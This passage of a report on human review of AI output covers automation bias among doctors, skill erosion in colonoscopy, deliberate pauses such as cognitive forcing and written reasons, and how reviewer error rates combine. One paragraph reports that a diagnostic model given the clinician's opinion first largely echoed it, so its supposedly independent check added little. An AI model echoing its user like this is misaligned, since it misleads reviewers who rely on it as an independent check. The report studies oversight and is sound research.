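The trial also cannot establish whether the training helped, because all the doctors had it. It does show that doctors can still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of instruction. Because the researchers chose the error rate, the trial is evidence of how wrong advice affects doctors, but not of how often advice is wrong in practice. Another trial with physicians trained in AI, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warning signals, which the next section covers.

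### Tumour cells and a ten-second clock

Rosbach and colleagues recorded a first judgement by asking 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The percentage matters because some genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates it, the laboratory may run the test on an unsuitable sample, find no mutation and give false reassurance.

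The participants first worked alone. At least two weeks later, they estimated the same images again, this time with predictions from a real AI system. About half the predictions were highly accurate and the rest contained substantial errors. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

The researchers used 25%, the minimum for one common test, as a cutoff and counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side as the image's reference value. Of the 560 estimates made with AI, 67 had moved across the cutoff to agree with the software. Correct advice had fixed a wrong estimate in 29 of these cases, and wrong advice had overturned a correct one in the other 38, or about 7% of the 560 estimates.

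The 7% is a share of all estimates, including the many in which the AI was right or the participant's first answer was already wrong. The rate must have been higher among the cases where wrong advice could have overturned a correct judgement. On the other hand, estimates of this kind vary a lot even without software, and no group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes may have been ordinary inconsistency between one look and the next.

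The AI still improved the estimates on average. Without a time limit, the typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7, and with the countdown it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. A department that tracked only average accuracy would have missed that more of the switches across the 25% line were harmful than helpful.

Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent. There were 19 overturned judgements with the countdown and 19 without. But those made under the countdown were off by 27.8 points on average, compared with 19.4 without it. With so few cases, this difference is weak evidence by itself. There is firmer evidence that people relied more on the advice when the clock was running. Average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it). Rosbach and colleagues point out that real time pressure usually comes from a long queue of cases,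 and people may respond to that differently.

### Whether experience protects reviewers

In the pathology experiment, more experienced participants relied less on the software. The researchers sorted them into four bands, from under 5 years of experience to over 15, and with each step up, reliance was 0.06 lower on the scale from 0 to 1. The measure includes movement towards both good and bad advice, so a lower score doesn't specifically show resistance to bad advice. A pathologist who ignored every prediction would have scored 0 and gained nothing from the accurate ones.

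Participants felt surer of their answers with AI than without, and the surer they felt while using it, the more they relied on it. Greater confidence in their unaided estimates was associated with slightly less reliance. A reviewer who feels certain after reading a draft may therefore feel that way because of the draft.

An older experiment offers the clearest comparison of wrong advice across levels of experience. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, and grade them on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested grade that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results:

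| Experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right, so those cases alone would give an employer little reason to prefer a senior reader. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists got more than twice as many images right as the least experienced, but still got most of them wrong.

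*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that these percentages do not carry over to practice, because the AI product was fictitious and a real one that was wrong in 30% of cases would soon lose its users' trust. The experiment is useful mainly for the ranking. Experience reduces the harm from wrong advice but does not remove it. This fits the pathology results and a finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often. The same review reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check, so seniority may matter most where a reviewer cannot quickly look up the answer.

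### When the model is usually right

These experiments make AI advice look dangerous partly because the researchers supplied so much bad advice. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a Swedish trial that measured the combined effect of good and bad advice in real screening of about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists working without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

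Dratsch and colleagues measured the harm from wrong suggestions, while the Swedish trial measured the net effect of correct and wrong advice in routine use, so the two results do not conflict. Some of the women in the trial may well have gone undiagnosed because of automation bias, but the gains were larger. A hospital deciding whether to adopt such a tool should give the Swedish result more weight, while the older experiment is more useful to a radiologist deciding how far to trust an agreement with the software.

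In diagnosis, the model may outperform the reviewer. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, order tests and debate the results like a panel. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Park (2026), in a Korean-language report for iNews24, adds that there were 304 hard cases and that physicians without references solved 22% of them.

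The gap is too large to dismiss, but the comparison somewhat favored the AI system. Revell (2026) notes in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that the physicians were generalists, and Park relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or whole teams would normally handle such cases. The cases were also simulated, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has begun working with Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, to study the system with real patients.

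Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes an earlier study from the same hospital and Harvard Medical School, in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors in a series of experiments, some with actual emergency department cases. In one case, the model found signs in the medical records that a patient had a history of lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body. Lupus can inflame the heart, and it turned out to explain the patient's illness. The ability to apply general knowledge to a particular person is therefore not limited to human experts, at least when the relevant facts are in the record.

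If the model is usually more accurate than the reviewer, the reviewer is more often the one who is wrong when they disagree. Suppose a model diagnoses 180 of 200 cases correctly, a doctor working alone diagnoses 150 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the model will be right in 45 cases, and only the doctor in 15. A doctor who always overrules the model in these 60 cases will fix 15 errors but introduce 45, ending with 150 correct diagnoses, compared with 180 for one who always defers to it. But if the doctor responds to each of the 60 disagreements by ordering a test or rereading the record, and this always reveals the right diagnosis, the total rises to 195.

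Professional knowledge is then most useful for deciding where to verify. The example is optimistic, because doctor and model tend to get the same difficult cases wrong, and a test won't resolve every disagreement. In the five cases where both are wrong, they may give the same answer, so nothing will prompt a closer look.

A reviewer may be worse than the model at diagnosing rare diseases or at legal research and still know facts about the case that the model was not given, such as the clot patient's dose. A nurse may have noticed that a patient is frightened of the treatment and unlikely to take it at home, and a lawyer may know that a client would rather lose money than testify. But somebody has to find out which facts the model had, which is difficult if the software does not display them.

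In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American clinicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 that compared the clinician's reasoning with its own. Clinicians scored 75% with ordinary resources and 82% or 85% with the AI, depending on whether the clinician or the AI gave an opinion first. The model alone scored about 90%, but the difference from the clinicians who used it was not statistically significant.

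Some clinicians had answered before seeing the AI's opinion, so the researchers could compare their answers from before and after. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8%). This was a better result than in the pathology experiment, where harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones, probably because the advice was better in this study.

The researchers also found that the clinician's opinion influenced the model. When the model received that opinion first, its supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the model went first. A reviewer who asks the model to check a hunch may therefore receive agreement that adds little evidence.

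Everett and colleagues designed their system in response to an earlier study in which physicians using a language model did significantly worse than the model alone. One proposed explanation was that the physicians lacked skill in writing prompts, but some of the gap may be due to underreliance on the model. Rosbach and colleagues similarly observed that pathologists seemed reluctant to accept predictions that contradicted their first estimates, whether or not the predictions were right.

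Underreliance attracts less attention than overreliance because it is harder to see. If a doctor signs a letter with an invented diagnosis, the draft shows where the error came from. If the doctor deletes a correct but surprising diagnosis, the patient also suffers, but the final letter looks like ordinary clinical judgement. A fair assessment of reviewers needs both the detection rate (the share of errors they catch) and the false correction rate (the share of correct outputs they wrongly change), because a reviewer who rejects everything would have a perfect detection rate.

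### Whether reliance on AI erodes skill

Years of AI use might weaken the skills of a reviewer who learned to diagnose without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. The usual measure of a doctor's skill there is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a polyp that can become cancerous).

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting software in late 2021 and then performed some colonoscopies with it and some without. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. They found adenomas in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. After adjustment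 for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later group.

Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades, and Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford who reviewed the study, lists several reasons for caution. The study was observational, and it is unclear whether patients were assigned at random to examinations without AI. The researchers did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. There were too few examinations to analyse each doctor separately. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but not significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

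Differences between the patients do not obviously explain the fall, however. The later group included more men, who have adenomas more often than women, and this would tend to raise the detection rate. Unmeasured differences could still have contributed to the fall.

Two other studies found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after its removal. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before they had the software and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after its removal. That final rate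 was not significantly different from the initial one once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. This is plausible, but a three-year Japanese study counts against it. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues describe a hospital that installed the software in half of its examination rooms, so its doctors also worked with and without AI during the same period. Across 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates maintained them.

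Neither study settles the question. Pedersen and colleagues note that ordinary learning over three years could have hidden some loss of skill in Japan. In Norway, three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The result for the experienced Norwegian doctors is statistically compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. That range excludes the Polish estimate of a 31% fall, but not a smaller fall, and the Polish and Norwegian studies measured slightly different things. A large and lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors looks unlikely, but a modest or temporary one remains possible.

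Budzyń and colleagues also worried that in trials comparing colonoscopies with and without AI, the doctors in the group without it may have used it elsewhere and become less alert. Part of AI's apparent benefit would then come from worse unaided work. A study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the American veterans' health system avoids much of this problem, because its comparison hospitals had not received AI devices. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals with the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The benefit did not depend on how long ago the doctors had qualified.

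The concern for trainees is that they may never acquire the skill. The limited evidence so far is mildly reassuring. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the independent work of six doctors. Those who had trained with AI detected adenomas more often than those who had trained without it, by 5.3 percentage points. With so few doctors, differences in talent could easily explain the gap. An editorial published with the veterans' study warned that the device might act as a crutch that causes a lack of skill and hides it until somebody takes the device away. A department that uses the software for every examination would have no record of unaided work that could reveal the problem.

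## Deliberate pauses in review

A reviewer able to spot an error can still approve it after a quick read. A deliberate pause is a planned stop between receiving an output and approving it, which gives the reviewer time to think. The output may be hidden for part of the pause so that the reviewer can consider the case before seeing it.

Pauses differ in what the reviewer has to do and when they happen. A bare wait only delays approval, for example by keeping the "approve" button on a discharge letter grey for 30 seconds. A pause with a task requires the reviewer to write down a diagnosis before seeing the model's, give a reason for accepting the draft, name an alternative, complete a checklist or do something similar. A triggered pause happens only when there is a warning sign, such as a dose in the letter that differs from the prescription record.

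Researchers use the term cognitive forcing for designs that make people think before they accept advice. Some simply make people wait, on the theory that they will use the time to work out an answer.

### Time-outs and checklists in medicine

The idea is older than AI drafting. In 2003 Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency physician, proposed cognitive forcing strategies to reduce diagnostic errors caused by biased thinking. One is the diagnostic time-out, in which a doctor stops before settling on a diagnosis and asks what else could explain the symptoms. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites research in which pausing at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias in advance. This fits the 2025 trial in Pakistan, where planted errors misled doctors despite 20 hours of AI training.

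Surgeons have tried pauses on a much larger scale. Teams using the World Health Organization's surgical checklist stop before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm details such as the patient's identity and the part of the body to operate on. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues examined 101 hospitals in Ontario, which had begun to require public reporting of checklist use. The death rate there went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

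Both studies compared results before and after the change, so other improvements could have affected either one. The Ontario hospitals also started with fewer deaths to prevent. But another plausible explanation for the weaker result is that some teams ticked the boxes without having the conversation, since a government can require a completed form much more easily than it can require attention.

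### Whether people accept output on a quick impression

The argument for pausing in AI review is that people accept output on a quick impression, that a stop makes them reason about it, and that reasoning reveals the error. If any of these claims is false in a particular setting, the pause will take time and catch few errors.

There is good evidence that people often judge quickly. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people generally preferred to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks.

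The way a chatbot's answer appears on the screen can greatly affect how people judge it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait*, analysed a natural experiment on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. The site sometimes wrote a new answer, which appeared gradually, and sometimes displayed a stored one all at once. Identical texts won 57% of decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters also called the instant answers incorrect more often, even though the words were the same, so some voters must have judged correctness by something other than the content.

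However, experienced professionals recognise familiar patterns quickly and often accurately, as Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge. The countdown in the pathology experiment also did not make automation bias more frequent, so haste does not fully explain it. Extra time may therefore do little unless the reviewer also changes how they check the output.

### The first test of cognitive forcing with AI advice

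Buçinca and colleagues ran the founding experiment on cognitive forcing in AI-assisted decisions. They analysed results from 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals and had to swap the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in each for a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave good suggestions for 75% of the meals. For the rest, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

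Some participants worked without AI, and others saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The researchers compared these arrangements with three forcing designs. In one, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion. In another, they made their own choice first and could then change it. In the last, they waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. The table shows how well participants chose the ingredient to remove.

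| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, showing its suggestion immediately reduced correct choices by 41 percentage points compared with no AI. The forcing designs recovered 19 of those points. Participants also had to choose a replacement, and few got both choices right when the AI was wrong: 3% with the immediate suggestion, 9% with forcing and 18% without AI.

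Forcing helped when the AI's suggestions were wrong, but it did not improve accuracy over all the meals. Together, these results imply that people did slightly worse when the AI was right, probably by about five points. Greater underreliance therefore seems to have offset some of the benefit of reducing overreliance. With a more accurate AI, there would be fewer wrong suggestions to catch and more correct ones to reject by mistake, so the same pause could make overall results worse.

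The researchers found no significant difference among the three forcing designs, so a bare wait may have worked as well as deciding first in this study. Participants could see the meal and the question during the wait, while the suggestion was still hidden, which let them work out their own answer. A reviewer who has already read a draft and is waiting for a button to unlock has much less reason to do so, and a bare wait may help them less.

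Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate suggestions. On average, they also liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, but those differences were not significant. Individual ratings showed a clearer pattern, in which people tended to handle wrong advice best when using the designs they liked and trusted least. A manager who chose a review tool based on staff preference could easily pick the one that lets more errors through.

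The benefits also varied with "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Among high scorers, forcing raised the share of wholly correct answers when the advice was wrong from 2% to 11%. Among low scorers, the share rose from 3% to 6%, not a significant change. The gap was smaller for the simpler task of identifying the ingredient to remove, where both groups improved significantly. High scorers were also the ones who liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less than the immediate suggestions.

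The participants were not professionals, the stakes were low and the study took about 15 minutes. It is good evidence that forcing can reduce overreliance, but a poor guide to how much forcing would help a lawyer or a doctor.

### What waiting alone does

Two studies of slow chatbots provide some evidence about what people do when they are simply made to wait. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people writing or advice tasks and delayed the start of every AI answer by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The delay's length had no detectable effect on how often people wrote new prompts, edited them or copied text.

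Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, only 5 described using it for the task, such as by rereading the instructions or planning the next question. Another 43 took the delay as a sign that the AI was thinking. People who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the answers as more thoughtful than those who waited 2 seconds, although the same model had written them all. A wait before a draft appears could therefore make it seem more careful to a reviewer than it is. Ratings of trust did not differ significantly, so it's unclear whether this would increase overreliance.

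Chen and colleagues studied delays in ordinary use of compar:IA. When an AI provider's servers were busy, answers took longer for reasons unrelated to their content. Slower answers did not win detectably more votes. But when the wait doubled, visitors were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a follow-up question, compared with an average of 23.1%. Most of this drop came from the longest waits. People sometimes ask follow-up questions to probe an answer they doubt, so a long wait might discourage some checking.

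These two studies mainly measured how people perceive answers and whether they stay engaged, and neither counted how many planted mistakes people found. They give no reason to expect much from a wait alone, but they cannot rule out a benefit for a professional who has the evidence open and knows what to look for.

### Asking for written reasons

A deliberate pause can include a task for the reviewer, such as writing down reasons. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this task in a data science course at an American university. Students wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for improving it. The researchers had instructed the model to make four suggestions sound and four flawed. The flaws were an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of possible results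 and an unsuitable structure.

In the main comparison, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, and another 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision. The detection rate, or share of flawed suggestions rejected, was 59% for students who gave reasons and 35% for those who only clicked. The false correction rate, or share of sound suggestions rejected, was 14% for students who gave reasons and 19% for those who only clicked, a difference that was not significant.

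This result is better than the meal experiment's, where people did better when the advice was wrong but seem to have done somewhat worse when it was good. Reasons may help people tell good suggestions from bad ones, while a simpler pause may only make them more reluctant to accept any suggestion. The two tasks were very different, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Extra clicks did not have the same effect. In a further group of 62 students who could accept all eight suggestions at once, 32% did so, compared with 31% of those who had to decide on each suggestion separately. Among students who gave written reasons, 16% accepted all eight, though the difference from separate clicks narrowly missed statistical significance. A review tool that makes a doctor click "confirm" beside every paragraph may therefore achieve little.

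It is less clear why writing reasons helped. It takes longer, and being asked for a reason may hint that some suggestions are bad. Tao and colleagues could not separate these effects from the effect of giving a reason. They point out that students who had only become suspicious would probably have rejected more of the sound suggestions too, and this did not happen.

Many of the reasons were shallow. Students justified flawed suggestions with phrases such as "stronger evidence" and "worth adding", or repeated the benefits that the AI had promised. Some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same words, "Not really necessary". They may have thought carefully but written little, or written something only to complete the form. These rejections counted as successes in the experiment, so the detection rate probably overstates how many flaws the students understood.

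### When thinking does not reveal the error

The suggestion with the invented theory shows how a reviewer can think about an output and still miss what is wrong with it. Of the 64 students who gave reasons, only 14 rejected it and mentioned a factual problem. Some of them had tried to find the theory or the journal, others noticed a conflict with what they knew about learning, and a few simply doubted it. Another 18 rejected the suggestion only because the theory was irrelevant to their argument or contradicted it. They might well have accepted an invented theory that supported their argument.

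A pause gives reviewers a chance to use what they know or can look up, but it can't supply a missing medical record or teach an unfamiliar subject. Tao and colleagues worry that written reasons may mostly help students who already know the field. The mammogram experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?* showed that expertise has limits too.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. The failure was most marked among people who scored low on need for cognition. One possible explanation is that reviewers could only reason about a patient's future behaviour because it had not happened yet, whereas participants in the meal experiment could see the food.

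The question the reviewer has to answer may also matter. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested pauses for reviewing AI plans, the lists of steps that some tools produce for a long task. In their experiment, 214 people each reviewed the plan and draft for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error (an unsuitable step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps) that carried over into the draft.

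The participants worked under four conditions. One group had no forcing task. Another had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. A third chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. The last group did both exercises.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most. People who answered it were significantly less likely to accept faulty work than those who answered the "what if" question. But they did not do significantly better than people with no forcing task, which is the comparison an employer would care about.

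A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, reversed the order of all four groups. The assumptions question went from the highest accuracy to the lowest, at 33%, compared with 52% for no forcing task. Tasks with planted errors also went from harder than the others to easier. These reversals suggest that the researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers in the adjusted analysis, in which case the assumptions question did help. The researchers do not explain the change, however, so the experiment is weak evidence for or against using such questions.

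Participants rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not significantly improve accuracy or reduce overreliance. Separate interviews with 12 people showed that the exercises often sent participants back to source material they had barely looked at before. A pause that leads a reviewer to open the source can reveal an error that thinking about the draft would not.

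### Stopping only at a warning

Reviewers could save time by pausing only when something suggests an error. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial in Pakistan, tested warnings of possible errors with 72 physicians trained in AI. They assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors.

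One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The rating was the average of assessments by three models from different developers. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The gain is encouraging, but the interval is wide, so the true effect could be small. The trial scored the quality of reasoning, not the share of planted errors that doctors caught. It also tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic lights together, so either could explain most of the improvement.

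This design did not force doctors to stop. A red light gave them a reason to look again, but it also showed that other models had rated the recommendation poorly. The doctors may have done better because they thought harder, because the light showed them which advice to distrust, or both. A hospital that added a pause without a reasonably accurate warning might not get the same result.

A warning can also fail to appear because three models share a mistake, and their green light could then make a reviewer less careful than no light would. Suppose a hospital's software flags 30 of 200 letters, including 8 of the 10 with a serious error. Pausing for two minutes on each flagged letter takes an hour, compared with almost seven hours for all 200. But the other two letters with serious errors have been marked as safe.

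### What pauses cost

The easiest drawback of deliberate pauses to measure is the time they take. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, students who did not simply accept everything took a median of about five minutes when they had to write reasons and two minutes when they did not. With the extra three minutes, students rejected roughly one more flawed suggestion each, because half of the eight suggestions were flawed. If only one suggestion in twenty were flawed and the effect stayed the same, students would have to write for about half an hour for each additional flawed suggestion they rejected.

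Irritation matters because people find ways around tools they dislike. In interviews by Ghosh and colleagues, one participant found the assumptions question "more annoying than helpful", and another complained that the "what if" question had interrupted their thinking. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist quoted by Communications of the ACM, expects professionals in fields such as medicine and law to tolerate more friction than consumers, who typically abandon demanding systems. This is plausible, since professionals have more to lose from an error. But a heavy workload may reduce their tolerance, for example when a doctor has forty letters to sign.

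Habituation means that people respond less to something as it becomes familiar. The experiments here were too short to measure it, typically taking participants an hour or less. It is a bad sign that students gave the same reason repeatedly within a single class, and the Ontario hospitals may be another. A reviewer who has typed "checked against record" many times can probably type it without opening the record. An employer that introduces a pause should therefore plant a few known errors in the first week and again after several months, to see whether reviewers still catch as many.

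Reviewers who decide first can become attached to a mistaken view. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that unrequested advice can provoke resistance when it contradicts what a person already thinks. The pathologists described earlier seemed to resist in this way. If the model is usually more accurate than the reviewer, this resistance can do more harm than the anchoring the pause was meant to prevent.

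The harm is avoidable, at least with a good model and an interested reviewer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who gave their opinion before seeing the AI's opinion still did better than with ordinary resources, though no better than those who saw it first. The clearest advantage of deciding first is a record of what the reviewer thought before the draft could influence them.

### Where a pause belongs and what to do in it

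For a diagnosis, a grade or a recommendation on a single case, the best time to pause is before the reviewer sees the model's answer. The reviewer should have the original evidence open and write down a provisional view in a line or two. If the model's answer differs, the reviewer should look for evidence that could settle the matter, such as a test result or the text of a rule, rather than automatically accept either answer. The reviewer should feel free to abandon the first view.

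This is impractical for a long document, since reviewers won't write their own version of a forty-page brief before checking it. A reviewer can instead use the pause to list the required contents, as described earlier, before opening the draft. Reviewers can give up a mistaken item on that list more easily than a mistaken diagnosis.

Before an AI agent starts a long task, it makes sense to pause and review its plan, because an error there can affect everything that follows. The reviewer should compare the plan with the original request and ask what it assumes. There is only weak evidence that any particular question helps, so one question that prompts the reviewer to reread the request is better than a long questionnaire.

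Another good place to pause is just before sign-off, at the claims that would do the most harm if false. The reviewer should open the source for each one and give a reason that names the evidence, such as "Prescription record, 3 May, 5 mg once daily" rather than "looks correct". Tao and colleagues similarly recommend prompts that tell people what to evaluate and what evidence to seek. If the evidence is missing or the reviewer does not understand it, more thinking is unlikely to help, and the reviewer should end the pause by requesting the record or asking a colleague who knows the subject.

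Checking the final version before sign-off can catch a different kind of failure. In the London case, the reviewer had noticed the false diabetes diagnosis but saved the wrong version of the summary. A screen showing the text about to enter the record, with the reviewer's changes marked, might have prevented the error. Requiring a written reason for accepting the draft would not have helped, because the reviewer had already decided to correct it.

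Few workplaces could use all of these stops on every output, and reviewers would probably get used to them if they did. Buçinca and colleagues suggest reserving the strongest forcing for the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Those would include cases with a warning, a serious possible harm or a disagreement between the reviewer and the model. An employer should also have someone fully check a few randomly chosen outputs without warnings against the evidence, since otherwise nobody will learn how many errors the warnings miss.

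## How much checking is worth doing

Checking a random sample of outputs shows an employer how often the model is wrong. That rate matters because the same reviewer can remove most of the errors from one batch and add errors to another.

### When review adds errors

Call the share of outputs that contain an error p, the reviewer's detection rate d and the false correction rate f. If the reviewer properly fixes every error they catch, and every false correction turns a good output into a bad one, then:

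error rate after review = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

The errors that remain after review are those the reviewer missed and those the reviewer introduced. Suppose a model makes an error in 1% of 10,000 outputs, and a reviewer corrects half of the errors but spoils 1% of the correct outputs. The reviewer removes 50 of the 100 errors and adds 99 new ones, which leaves 149 and raises the error rate from 1% to 1.49%.

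The same reviewer would be useful with a less accurate model. Review lowers the error rate when pd is greater than (1 − p)f. For this reviewer, that happens when p is above about 2%.

Some reviewers object to correct output far more often than that. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and objected to 44% of planted errors and 10% of correct ratings. If every objection led to a change, their review would reduce errors only if the system got more than about 19% of its ratings wrong. But checking the evidence before changing a rating might show that many of the objections were wrong.

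The formula gives every error the same weight. A doctor who corrects a tenfold overdose in one letter but introduces the wrong ward in two others leaves more errors than before but makes patients safer.

Reviewers can raise d simply by objecting more often, but f rises too. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) models checking tasks with signal detection theory, which separates a person's willingness to object from their ability to tell errors from correct work. Opening the source improves reviewers' ability to tell the two apart, whereas a reminder to be careful may change only their willingness to object.

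Good estimates of d and f for professionals are scarce. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies that objectively measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should, and 20 of them tested novices.

### Why a more accurate model can let more errors through

Better models tend to produce more work for review. Suppose reviewers never introduce errors into correct outputs. An office receives 1,000 outputs, 10% of them wrong, and its reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so 20 get through. It then switches to a model that is wrong only 1% of the time and uses it for 10,000 outputs. If the reviewers now catch 50% of the errors, 50 get through, even though the new model's error rate is a tenth of the old one's.

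Both batches contain 100 errors, so the whole increase comes from the lower detection rate. The work has also become more tedious, because reviewers used to find an error in every 12 or 13 outputs and now find one in every 200.

Research on visual search suggests that detection may fall as errors become rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for targets in images and varied how often a target was present. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, so d fell from 93% to 70%.

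Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security staff, who look for targets that are rarer than most laboratory targets. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that breast screening in North America finds perhaps three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

One explanation for why people miss rare targets is habit: people who almost always answer "nothing there" start to give that answer faster, sometimes before they have finished looking. Another explanation is boredom. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's attention drifted while they searched for targets present in 10% or 50% of trials. They concluded in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* that drifting attention was the main cause of the misses.

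The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies. Making people respond more slowly did not help, which is another reason to doubt that a pause alone improves review. Pairing two searchers did not help either. The only remedy that worked was inserting short bursts of trials with many targets and telling people how they had done, but this also increased false alarms.

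It is unclear how far these results apply to reading. No experiment seems to have varied the error rate in AI-written text or code and measured how many errors reviewers caught. Two related experiments make a similar effect plausible.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* starts with a simple model of a recruiter who can either follow an AI's recommendation without any effort or make an effort and get the decision right. The recruiter makes the effort only when the AI's signal leaves enough doubt. If the AI is useless, the recruiter always makes the effort and is always right, while a perfect AI makes the effort unnecessary. An AI between these extremes can be good enough that the recruiter no longer makes the effort but still be wrong some of the time, so a better AI can lead to worse decisions.

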